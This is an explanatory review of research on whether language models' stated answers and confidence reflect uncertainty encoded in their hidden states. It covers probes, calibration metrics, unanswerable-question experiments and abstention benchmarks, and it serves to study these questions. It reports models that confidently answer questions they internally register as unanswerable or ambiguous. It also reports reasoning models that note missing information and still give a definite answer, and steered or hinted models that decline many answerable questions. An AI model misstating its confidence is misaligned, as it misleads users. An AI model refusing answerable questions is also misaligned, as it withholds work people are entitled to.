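# Do language models' outputs express the uncertainty inside them? The effects of prompting, size and training

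## Internal signals, output channels and how their agreement is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its answers tend to sound equally confident whether or not they are right. But while processing a question, the model computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that these often carry information about whether the question is ambiguous or unanswerable, or whether the model is about to get it wrong. Researchers have used many different measures of how much of this information reaches the reader, and some results that look contradictory are about different quantities.

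### One question, from input to answer

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?" Aileen Quinn played her in the 1982 film, Alicia Morton in the 1999 version and Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 version. A careful respondent would ask which film, or name all three actresses.

A model first turns each token of the question into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers (a few dozen in mid-sized models) then updates these vectors, with each layer adding its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The vector for a given token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. The hidden state of the last token in the prompt matters most here, because the model predicts its next word from it and it can hold information from the whole question. If some component of this vector were large when a question has several readings and small when it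 has one, that component would be an internal signal of ambiguity.

The model converts the final hidden state h into a word using a second set of vectors, the readout, which has one row w for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product h · w, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If we treat each first name as a single token, the choice between "Aileen" and "Alicia" depends only on h · (w_Aileen − w_Alicia). Any part of h at right angles to that difference has no effect on the choice. So the ambiguity component can be present in the hidden state without shifting the odds between the names or raising the odds of a word like "Which" that might begin a clarifying question.

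*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of this first kind of loss from grammar. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early training snapshot of Pythia-1B scores "is" higher than "are". The readout from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scores "are" higher. The hidden state already held the information needed to choose the right word, but the early readout did not yet use it correctly.

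Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for Aileen, 0.3 for Quvenzhané and 0.1 for Alicia (invented numbers). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model writes "Aileen" every time, and "Quinn" follows almost automatically. The answer doesn't show that the other two names had a combined probability of 0.4.

If a user then asks "How sure are you?", the model computes new hidden states, this time with its own answer in the input, and generates a number through the same readout and token-by-token choice. It might well write "95%". The question has also shifted a little, since Aileen Quinn is a correct answer on one reading and high confidence in her is therefore not exactly wrong. Models also seem to give a handful of numbers most often. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers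 from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 0.5. The values clustered at the high end for wrong answers too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, call stated confidence a "lossy channel" because, if many internal states produce the same score, the score cannot distinguish them.

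### Ambiguous, unanswerable or merely doubtful

Small changes to the Annie question give three different problems:

- "Who played Annie?" has more than one reasonable interpretation. It is ambiguous.
- "Who played Annie in the 1999 film?", with the instruction to answer from a passage that covers only the film's budget, is clear but unanswerable. The passage does not settle it.
- The same question without the passage is clear and has an answer. The only doubt is whether the model has learned it.

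A model could know all three casts perfectly and still face the first problem. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* and other technical papers mark the difference with two terms: *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) uses epistemic uncertainty for a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty for variation that comes from the question or the language. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, prefer to speak of denotational uncertainty where the doubt is about what a question means, and they write the probability of an answer a to a question q as a sum over its possible meanings d:

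P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) · P(d | q)

With invented numbers, a model that knows every cast but gives the 1982 film a 0.6 chance of being the one intended would give "Aileen Quinn" a probability of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the question specifies the 1982 film but the model only half remembers the cast, the answer might also get 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The output probability alone therefore can't show whether the model needs a clearer question or lacks the fact. Cole and colleagues found answer probabilities somewhat useful for detecting gaps in knowledge but not for detecting ambiguity. Their best method for predicting which questions human raters had marked as ambiguous was 58% accurate, while labeling every question ambiguous would have been 53% accurate.

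Datasets also blur this distinction. Cole and colleagues cite a count in which more than half the questions in the open-domain version of Natural Questions, a widely used collection of real search queries, leave something unspecified. A study that uses such questions to test whether a model can detect its own errors is therefore partly a study of ambiguity. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) measures whether a model has the knowledge to answer. It assumes that its datasets are clean enough to ignore ambiguity, but acknowledges that some probably remains.

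In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) look for an internal signal that a model's sampled answers will disagree with one another, whether or not any are right. A model that has firmly learned something false would score as certain on this measure.

### Where uncertainty can show

Output probabilities are the channel closest to the hidden state. Many users never see them, but researchers can get them from open models and some commercial ones. They are easy to use for multiple-choice questions, where each option is one token. They are harder to use for free text, because the probability of a single answer is split across different wordings, such as "Aileen Quinn" and "It was Aileen Quinn".

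Sampling avoids this problem. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how much the answers vary. Suppose ten samples give Quinn six times, Wallis three times and Morton once. Cole and colleagues would score confidence either as the share of samples that match the greedy answer (0.6 if that answer is Quinn) or as one minus the number of distinct answers over the number of samples (1 − 3/10 = 0.7). Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing and then computes −Σ p ln p over the groups, which comes to about 0.90 here. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 1.10 if the three answers were equally common. Zhang and colleagues estimate each group's probability from the model's output probabilities instead of from counts. All these methods are slow, since ten samples take roughly ten times as long as one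 answer.

The remaining channels are visible to an ordinary user. Hedging words ("I think", "possibly") come most naturally in conversation, but it's hard to say what number they stand for. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) derives a number for each phrase from the model's own usage. It takes every sentence in which the model uses the phrase, measures agreement as the share of resampled responses that don't contradict the sentence, and averages the results. If "perhaps" goes with 80% agreement in one set of questions and 50% in another, it has no stable meaning for that model. Numeric confidence avoids this problem, though the scale varies between studies: 0 to 10, 0 to 100, or ten verbal grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

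Abstention is a yes-or-no decision that depends on both a model's confidence and its policy for when to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline. They treat the decision as two steps, in which the model forms an internal confidence and then answers if that confidence clears a threshold. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the implied threshold was about 77%. Abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models, and a model that abstained less than another may have been more confident or may just have had a lower threshold. The prompt also matters. The one in this study warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The best-known experiment on unanswerable questions, by Aviv Slobodkin and colleagues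 in 2023, compared prompts with and without a similar hint.

Su and Cardie count direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions separately because only a clarifying question points specifically to ambiguity. A single response can count as more than one type.

A model's output channels depend on its training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, so it may continue "Who played Annie?" with another quiz question. Post-training uses worked examples, human preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant that follows requests. An instruction-tuned model will give a confidence score when asked for one. Zhang and colleagues had to put two worked examples in the prompt to show a base model the format before it would give a score. Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models can therefore involve different prompts as well as different training.

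### Twenty questions and three channels

Suppose a model answers twenty questions, and its hidden states contain a perfectly calibrated estimate of the probability that each answer is right. The estimate is 0.9 for ten questions, and nine of those answers are right. It is 0.5 for the other ten, and five are right. Overall accuracy is 14 out of 20, or 0.70.

Three hypothetical versions of the model, called channels A, B and C, differ only in the confidence they state. Channel A gives 0.95 on every question. Channel B gives 0.95 on the first ten questions and 0.85 on the second ten. Channel C gives 0.70 on every question.

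| | First ten | Second ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal estimate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |
| Channel A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.50 |
| Channel B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.233 | 0.74 |
| Channel C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Channel A has one bin and a gap of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Channel B has a gap of 0.05 on half the questions and 0.35 on the other half, which averages to 0.20. Channel C has no gap. The choice of bins can matter a good deal.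 In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, a probe's ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when they used ten bins instead of fifteen.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Our model has 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which make 84 pairs. Under Channel B, the right answer scores higher in 9 × 5 = 45 pairs, and 9 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 34 pairs are ties. The AUROC is therefore (45 + 17) / 84, or about 0.74, exactly the same as for the internal estimate. Under Channels A and C, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

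C is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs contain none of the information that distinguished one question from another. B's outputs contain all of it, even though B's ECE is not much better than A's. Anyone with a set of marked answers could correct B by reading 0.95 as 0.9 and 0.85 as 0.5, but no relabelling can correct C. A channel's ECE, whether low or high, is therefore not evidence of whether per-question information reached the output.

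The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can mislead because it combines both properties in one number. A standard decomposition writes it as calibration error (here in squared form) minus resolution, which measures how well the scores sort questions into easier and harder groups, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. This gives 0.0625 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.2325 for B and 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for C. Lower is better, so C ranks ahead of B, even though only B's scores sort the questions at all. B's inflated confidence adds more to its score than its sorting subtracts.

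All three measures compare confidence with correctness. Association compares two signals with each other, usually as a correlation across questions. B's correlation with the internal estimate is 1, while A and C never vary, so their correlations are undefined. The average distance between two signals is a poor substitute because it doesn't distinguish B from C, which are both 0.20 away from the internal estimate on average.

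Real models show a similar pattern. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that on clean images the stated and internal confidence of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, look alike on a standard calibration plot. But stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.49, and internal confidence has one of 0.92. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. After they rescaled stated confidence to match accuracy, it had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). It stayed calibrated largely by clustering near the average success rate, much as Channel C does.

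An AUROC of 0.74 also leaves many right and wrong answers hard to tell apart. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 has to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring errors down to 5%. So readers would still see plenty of confident mistakes even if a model fully expressed its internal signal.

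### Present, used and stated

"The model knows it's unsure" can mean three things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that its hidden states contain information about its uncertainty, that it uses this information, or that it states its uncertainty in its output.

The standard tool for testing whether a signal is present inside a model is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a label such as "ambiguous" or "will be wrong". A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Researchers fit the probe on some questions and test it on others. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested probes on 80 yes-or-no questions whose prompts contradict common sense, such as by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models they tested, a probe recovered the answer the prompt supported at least 96.9%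 of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Results like this need controls, such as a second probe fitted on shuffled labels, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself.

A probe can extract information from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use that information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in small networks that process nested brackets. Probes could read three properties of the bracket structure from the hidden states, but removing the directions that encoded two of them (depth and distance) barely affected performance. The networks relied on the third, the identity of the most recent unclosed bracket.

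To show that a model uses an internal signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Their vector was the difference between the average hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Steering in opposite directions along it moved the abstention rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B between 66.5% and 7.0%. This is strong evidence that something along the vector's direction drives abstention, but only in one model and on one type of question.

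What the model uses a signal for also matters. When Ding and Zhang erased the direction they had found from one model's hidden states, the difference between its predictions for paired questions with opposite answers shrank by 96%. Pushing the hidden state along the same direction barely changed the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers. The model apparently used the direction to distinguish the questions, but this direction alone was not enough to control the reply. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that includes the particular task for which a system uses information.

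To show that a model states its uncertainty, a study has to compare the output with the internal signal question by question. Comparing the output with correctness isn't enough, since Channel C would score perfectly on a calibration test. Yona and colleagues make the same point about a model that hedges every answer equally, because its hedges may match its overall error rate and still reveal nothing about any particular answer. Even a strong per-question match doesn't show that the output draws on the internal signal, since a model might state low confidence on topics that merely look hard. To rule that out, a study needs another intervention. It has to change the internal signal while keeping the question the same, and check whether the stated confidence changes too.

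## Unanswerable questions asked with and without a hint

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) compared what a model encodes with what it says by asking the same questions about short passages under two prompts. Only one prompt mentioned that the passage might not contain the answer. They measured how well the model's replies separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and how well a probe could do the same from its hidden states. The hint made a huge difference to the replies' performance but almost none to the probe's.

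### Three models, three datasets and two prompts

The three instruction-tuned models were Google's Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion), and Meta's OPT-IML (30 billion). Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

The questions came from three reading-comprehension datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about single paragraphs, including plausible ones that the paragraph doesn't answer. The researchers made some of the Google searches in Natural Questions unanswerable by pairing each of these with the wrong paragraph that was closest to it in meaning. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) later reused this set and included an example that pairs a search for when the NBA added the three-point line with a passage about a soccer league that also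 had one. MuSiQue questions need facts from several paragraphs, and in the unanswerable versions a similar but unhelpful paragraph replaces at least one of them.

Both prompts began "Given the following passage and question, answer the question." For SQuAD and Natural Questions, the hint added the sentence "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'." For MuSiQue, it added "If there is no correct answer, reply 'N/A'." The researchers chose these wordings using separate development questions. They also tried telling the model to reply "IDK" if it didn't know the answer, which gave the worst results for every model on every dataset. Flan-T5 gave the expected reply to 85% of the SQuAD development questions with the "unanswerable" wording, but only 60.5% with "IDK".

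A reply counted as declining if it matched any of a list of phrases such as "unanswerable", "unknown" or "I don't know". Anything else counted as an attempt to answer, whether right or wrong. The score was F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of declined questions that were unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. A model scores well only if both are high.

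The probe is a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, fitted to the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token for 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. Each combination of model, dataset and prompt has its own probe. The table gives F1 for both the replies and the probes.

| Model | Dataset | Replies, no hint | Replies, hint | Probe, no hint | Probe, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
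| Flan-T5 (11B) | SQuAD | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | SQuAD | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | SQuAD | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
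| OPT-IML (30B) | Natural Questions | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 84.9 |

The largest increase was Flan-T5's on Natural Questions, where its score rose from 5.7 without the hint to 85.6 with it, while the probe's score stayed at 86. The published scores imply that the model declined about 3% of the unanswerable questions without the hint and about 81% with it.

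Some of these F1 scores are less impressive than they look. The Natural Questions test set has 7,719 unanswerable questions and 3,489 answerable ones, so a program that declined every question would score 81.6. The hinted replies and the probe both score only a few points higher. SQuAD is better evidence because its test set is almost evenly split, and declining every question would score just 66.7. On MuSiQue, the same program would score 57.4, which is higher than OPT-IML scored even with the hint. OPT-IML on MuSiQue is also the main exception to the general pattern, since the hint raised the probe's score by more than nine points and the replies still scored 31 points below the probe.

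### Lower-ranked answers, other datasets and erasure

In a second experiment, Slobodkin and colleagues looked for abstentions among the model's lower-ranked answers. Beam search keeps several partial answers as the model writes, produces k complete candidates, and normally outputs the most probable one. The researchers replaced that top answer with "unanswerable" if any of the k candidates was an abstention. They call this beam relaxation, and they used it without the hint.

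Keeping more candidates made it more likely that at least one was an abstention. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, relaxation raised F1 from 50.1 to 65.4. This suggests that some of the information had already reached the output probabilities and was lost only when the model picked its top answer. Relaxation usually lowered F1 only slightly on answerable questions, so abstentions can't have been common among the candidates for those questions. The largest loss was 8.7 F1 points, for OPT-IML on MuSiQue with seven candidates.

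The researchers also tested each probe on the datasets it hadn't seen. A probe that had only learned quirks of SQuAD, such as a typical style of trick question, should fail on Google searches. F1 fell but stayed well above that of probes fitted to the model's first layer, where a token's vector doesn't yet depend on the rest of the text. This is a weak comparison, because the first-layer probes scored between 15 and 48, and a program that declined every question would beat all of them. Lavi and colleagues ran a similar test on two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Their version of this classifier identified about 87% of unanswerable questions on the dataset it came from, but its recall dropped by an average of 30.2% on the others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) likewise reports that linear probes were about 90% accurate on familiar data but had uneven results elsewhere.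 These probes seem to learn something general about answerability, along with a fair amount that is specific to their training sets.

Lavi and colleagues used a simpler method that generalized better. They subtracted the average hidden state on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones, and scored each new question by how far its hidden state pointed in the resulting direction. Recall fell by only 7.4% on unseen datasets. Much of the remaining error came from the cutoff between "answerable" and "unanswerable", which needed adjusting for each dataset.

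Slobodkin and colleagues used erasure to test whether a model uses this information, which probing and transfer do not show. Erasure changes the hidden states as little as possible while removing everything a linear probe could use to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. They tried it only on Flan-UL2 with SQuAD, at the first generated token and without the hint. F1 for detecting unanswerable questions dropped from 50.1 to 31.2. The exact-match scores imply that the model declined about a third of the unanswerable questions before erasure and fewer than a fifth after it.

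So the erased information did affect the replies. But erasure also hurt performance on answerable questions, where exact match fell from 87.1% to 82.0% and F1 from 94.1 to 91.8. Erasing an unrelated direction would have shown how much of the main effect was general damage. The erasure was also done at the last layer, which feeds straight into the readout, so any difference there that favors the word "unanswerable" will directly affect that word's score. This result is little help in explaining how earlier layers handle answerability, or why the signal failed to change the reply on the two-thirds of unanswerable questions that the model was already answering.

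### Obedience, thresholds and the next word

The plain prompt tells the model to answer the question, so a model that follows instructions will tend to produce an answer. Some apparent overconfidence is therefore probably the result of following the prompt. The hint tells the model that it may decline and gives it a word to use when it does.

A side experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues supports this reading. They put two worked examples in the prompt and varied where the hint appeared. For Flan-T5 on MuSiQue, F1 was 13.6 with two answerable examples and no hint. Making one example unanswerable raised it to 51.3, while stating the hint in the instructions instead raised it to 74.2. Combining the two gave 75.4, hardly better than the instruction alone. Results for Flan-UL2 were similar, but OPT-IML gained noticeably from the combination.

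The hint also made models decline some questions that they could have answered, as we would expect if it mainly lowers the threshold for declining. F1 on answerable questions fell in all nine comparisons, by 6.7 points on average (the paper reports 8.3%, which is the relative drop). The drop was only 1.5 points for Flan-UL2 on SQuAD but 15.9 for OPT-IML on Natural Questions. The scores for Flan-T5 on Natural Questions imply that, with the hint, it wrongly declined about 18% of the answerable questions. It declined 81% of the unanswerable ones, so it was clearly distinguishing between the two, but a user would notice the missing answers.

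Some of these errors may be due to wrong labels in the dataset. Lavi and colleagues checked 50 of their method's mistakes on Natural Questions and found that 18 of the labels were wrong. For example, one question asks where in the body the ileum is, and it is labelled "unanswerable" even though the passage says the ileum is the final part of the small intestine. They checked only cases where the method and the label disagreed, so the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is probably much lower, but even a perfect reader would score below 100 on it.

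A more serious objection is that the probe might succeed just by detecting whether the model's next word will be "unanswerable", since it reads the last layer at the first generated token, which determines that word. With the hint, this could explain most of the probe's score. Without the hint, it can't explain all of it, because Flan-T5 declined to answer only 3% of unanswerable Natural Questions and the probe still scored 86.1. But the last layer also determines the runner-up words, and beam relaxation found abstentions among them, so the probe and the beam experiment may both be measuring how close the model came to abstaining. The probe could also be detecting a difference between the first words of invented answers and those of real ones.

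Evidence from earlier layers would help here. Lavi and colleagues' direction worked best near the middle of the network, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layers 26 to 27 of 48 in Gemma. However, all their inputs instructed the model to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate, and they chose among candidate directions by how much each one raised the probability of the token "un". Neither study reports the cleaner test of probing middle layers with no hint in the prompt.

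Steering raises a related doubt about what this direction represents. When the same researchers added it to the hidden states at the highest strength they tried, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it cut these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. This is strong evidence that the direction affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents "the passage doesn't settle this". *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar vector, built only from question-answering data, to conversational openers. Models withheld a reply to 8–14% of these without steering and 64–90% with it. Given "Hey man, what's up?", a steered Llama model replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. The vector may represent a general tendency to withhold answers, which unanswerable questions happen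 to trigger.

### The evidence on size

Slobodkin and colleagues observe that larger models tended to do better without a hint, and that the hint seemed to make size less important. Without a hint, scores rose consistently with size only on Natural Questions, from 5.7 to 13.8 to 21.8. The 20-billion-parameter model beat the 30-billion one on SQuAD, and the 11-billion model beat the 20-billion one on MuSiQue. With the hint, the smallest model had the best score on two of the three datasets.

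Three models are too few to settle this anyway. The largest, OPT-IML, comes from a different family from the other two and had different training data, so its results could reflect its training as easily as its size. The results with two worked examples in the prompt also break the pattern. Without a hint, OPT-IML's SQuAD score fell from 43.9 with no examples to 10.0 with two, against 52.6 for Flan-T5 and 67.7 for Flan-UL2 with two. OPT-IML also came last on MuSiQue with two examples. Perhaps two answerable examples led OPT-IML to treat every question as answerable, but the same examples raised both Flan models' scores.

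### Abstention in newer models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, ran a much broader test of 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These include SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, as well as questions with false premises, questions about recent events, and medical or mathematical problems with a key fact missing. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but leaves out the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. Hedging, asking for clarification and pointing out what is missing all count as abstention, so a model can succeed in many more ways than with the 2023 phrase list. A small language model judged the replies, with 88% accuracy on a sample labeled by people.

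Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set. Average recall was nearly the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. This is a better comparison of sizes than the 2023 one because the models belong to one family.

A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) describing when not to answer still raised recall without much loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, which they take to be an inability to reason about uncertainty. The probe results suggest that, for at least some questions, the model may instead have the information that the question is unanswerable but answer by default. Even when instructed to decline, the two newer models that Lavi and colleagues tested flagged fewer unanswerable questions in their replies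 than a probe did, whereas the hint had closed most of that gap for the Flan models.

An independent re-implementation, Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, has results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,100 questions. Three of the four scores it compares with the original are within five percentage points (0.911 against 0.93 on grade-school math, for example), and the fourth is 14 points lower. More surprisingly, precision was only 0.542, so nearly half of the model's abstentions were on questions it should have answered. The original study concentrates on recall because precision was generally high. Precision depends on the mix of questions, and this was a small subset, but the result is still a good reason not to judge a model by recall alone.

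*AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of working before they answer, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training, and it fell even on math and science, where this training improves accuracy. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat on one math dataset and fell on another. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave the user a definite answer.

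Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same problem even with a hint in the prompt. They told every model that the task might be missing information and to abstain if it was. Across six model families, performance dropped more from answerable to unanswerable questions in reasoning models than in their instruction-tuned counterparts. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their working, then carried on. The researchers attribute the gap to reasoning training, which is plausible, but some of their pairs are better matched than others. For example, they compared DeepSeek's distilled 8B model with Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama, and the two companies' training may differ in other ways.

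The same study found that people did better than all the reasoning models. But the 83 participants had a strong hint, because they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before writing anything. The models had to raise the problem themselves in a free reply.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked inside reasoning models for the kind of gap that the 2023 experiment found. They gave five models unsolvable versions of competition math problems from an existing dataset, such as ones with a key condition deleted, and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. When they failed, they sometimes invented an answer and sometimes kept returning to the same difficulty until they ran out of their 10,000 tokens.

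Yet for most of the models, a probe could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. When the researchers interrupted runs that had got stuck and asked for an immediate answer, more than half could produce a correct "I don't know". This resembles the 2023 result but is weaker evidence of a hidden signal, because by that point the model may already have written that a condition is missing, and the probe could be detecting that text. The researchers also asked interrupted models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

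Within each model family in this study, abstention rose with size, from 21% for the 7B version of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models to 37% for the 14B version, and from 47% for Qwen3 8B to 54% for Qwen3 14B. Family mattered at least as much as size, since Qwen3 8B abstained more often than the 14B distilled model. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found no steady improvement with size or with stronger reasoning, and its own 3B model, trained to abstain, matched or beat much larger ones.

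*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. On math word problems with missing information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each abstained on 62% and GPT-5.2 on 68%, with no false alarms. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to abstain did so on 57%. These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 53 unanswerable problems, in which case the best and worst models differ by only six problems.

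On questions about recent events that were labeled unanswerable, Gemini 3 abstained 20% of the time, GPT-5.2 36% and Claude 73%. Pan and colleagues attributed GPT-5.2's rate to overconfidence. But *AbstentionBench* treats these questions as unanswerable because the answer changed after a model's training data ended, and its original labels rely on changes in late 2024. If Pan and colleagues kept those labels, a newer model could know the updated answers. Gemini 3 also had the highest accuracy on this dataset, at 82%, as one would expect if it knew them.

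## How other prompts change what models say about ambiguity and confidence

A hint that a passage may not contain the answer makes models decline to answer far more often. Prompts about ambiguity and confidence can have similarly large effects. Researchers have asked models to judge whether a question is ambiguous, to hedge in line with their confidence, to reason before they rate their confidence, and to put probabilities into words. It is fairly easy to make a model sound less certain with a prompt, but harder to show that the prompt makes it less certain on the questions that warrant it.

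### Answering a question and judging it

Su and Cardie gave ten models the same 1,000 questions with two different prompts. The questions came from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators marked which search queries in Natural Questions have more than one meaning. They marked 575 of the 1,000 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. With the first prompt, the model only had to answer the question. The second described the model as an expert on ambiguity, listed signs to look for (such as a question that could refer to different time periods), and asked for a verdict on whether the question was ambiguous, a reason, and any alternative interpretations.

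Eight of the ten models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. But when the task was to answer the same questions, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them, and seven did so on less than 1%. Seven models answered more than 95% of the time, and the lowest rate was 86%. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing" and suggest that training rewards direct answers.

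Adding Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but it made clarifying questions even rarer. The rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 4.9% to 2.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The few clarifying questions were often misplaced. When given no passages, Haiku responded with a clarifying question slightly more often to clear questions (5.4%) than to ambiguous ones. Sonnet was more selective, doing so for 0.2% of clear questions and 2.3% of ambiguous ones.

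These rates are also rough, because GPT-5 nano, the model that classified the replies, was inconsistent. Its instructions defined a reply as "only answered" if it had an answer but no refusal or clarifying question. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused and asked for clarification on 0.3%, so at least 99.2% of its replies should count as "only answered". The published figure is 91.7%. Clarifying questions were clearly very rare, but the rates are too rough to show that one model's 0.7% is meaningfully higher than another's 0.3%.

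As in the unanswerability experiments, the models answered partly because they were told to. But an appendix lists accuracy for runs with a setting called "refuse if ambiguous". GPT-4o scored 53.6% on ambiguous questions with this setting and 53.4% without it. If it had refused every question it labels ambiguous when asked, it could have scored at most about 20%, so the setting probably produced few refusals.

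Newer models also rarely ask follow-up questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real requests to a commercial assistant. Over half of the requests lacked important information, such as the budget for a laptop recommendation. The models asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of these cases, and larger models did not do clearly better.

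### Hits, false alarms and the cutoff

The "knowing" part of Su and Cardie's claim depends on how the models judged clear questions. GPT-4o labelled 462 of the 575 ambiguous questions ambiguous (a hit rate of 80.3%), but also 263 of the 425 clear ones (a false-alarm rate of 61.9%). It was right on 624 of the 1,000 questions, while always answering "ambiguous" would have been right on 575. That margin of about five points is similar to the one Cole and colleagues' best method had over its baseline.

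Annotators may have missed a second reading in some of the "clear" questions. The rewrites are a useful check because people wrote each one to have a single interpretation. GPT-4o labelled 65.4% of them ambiguous too.

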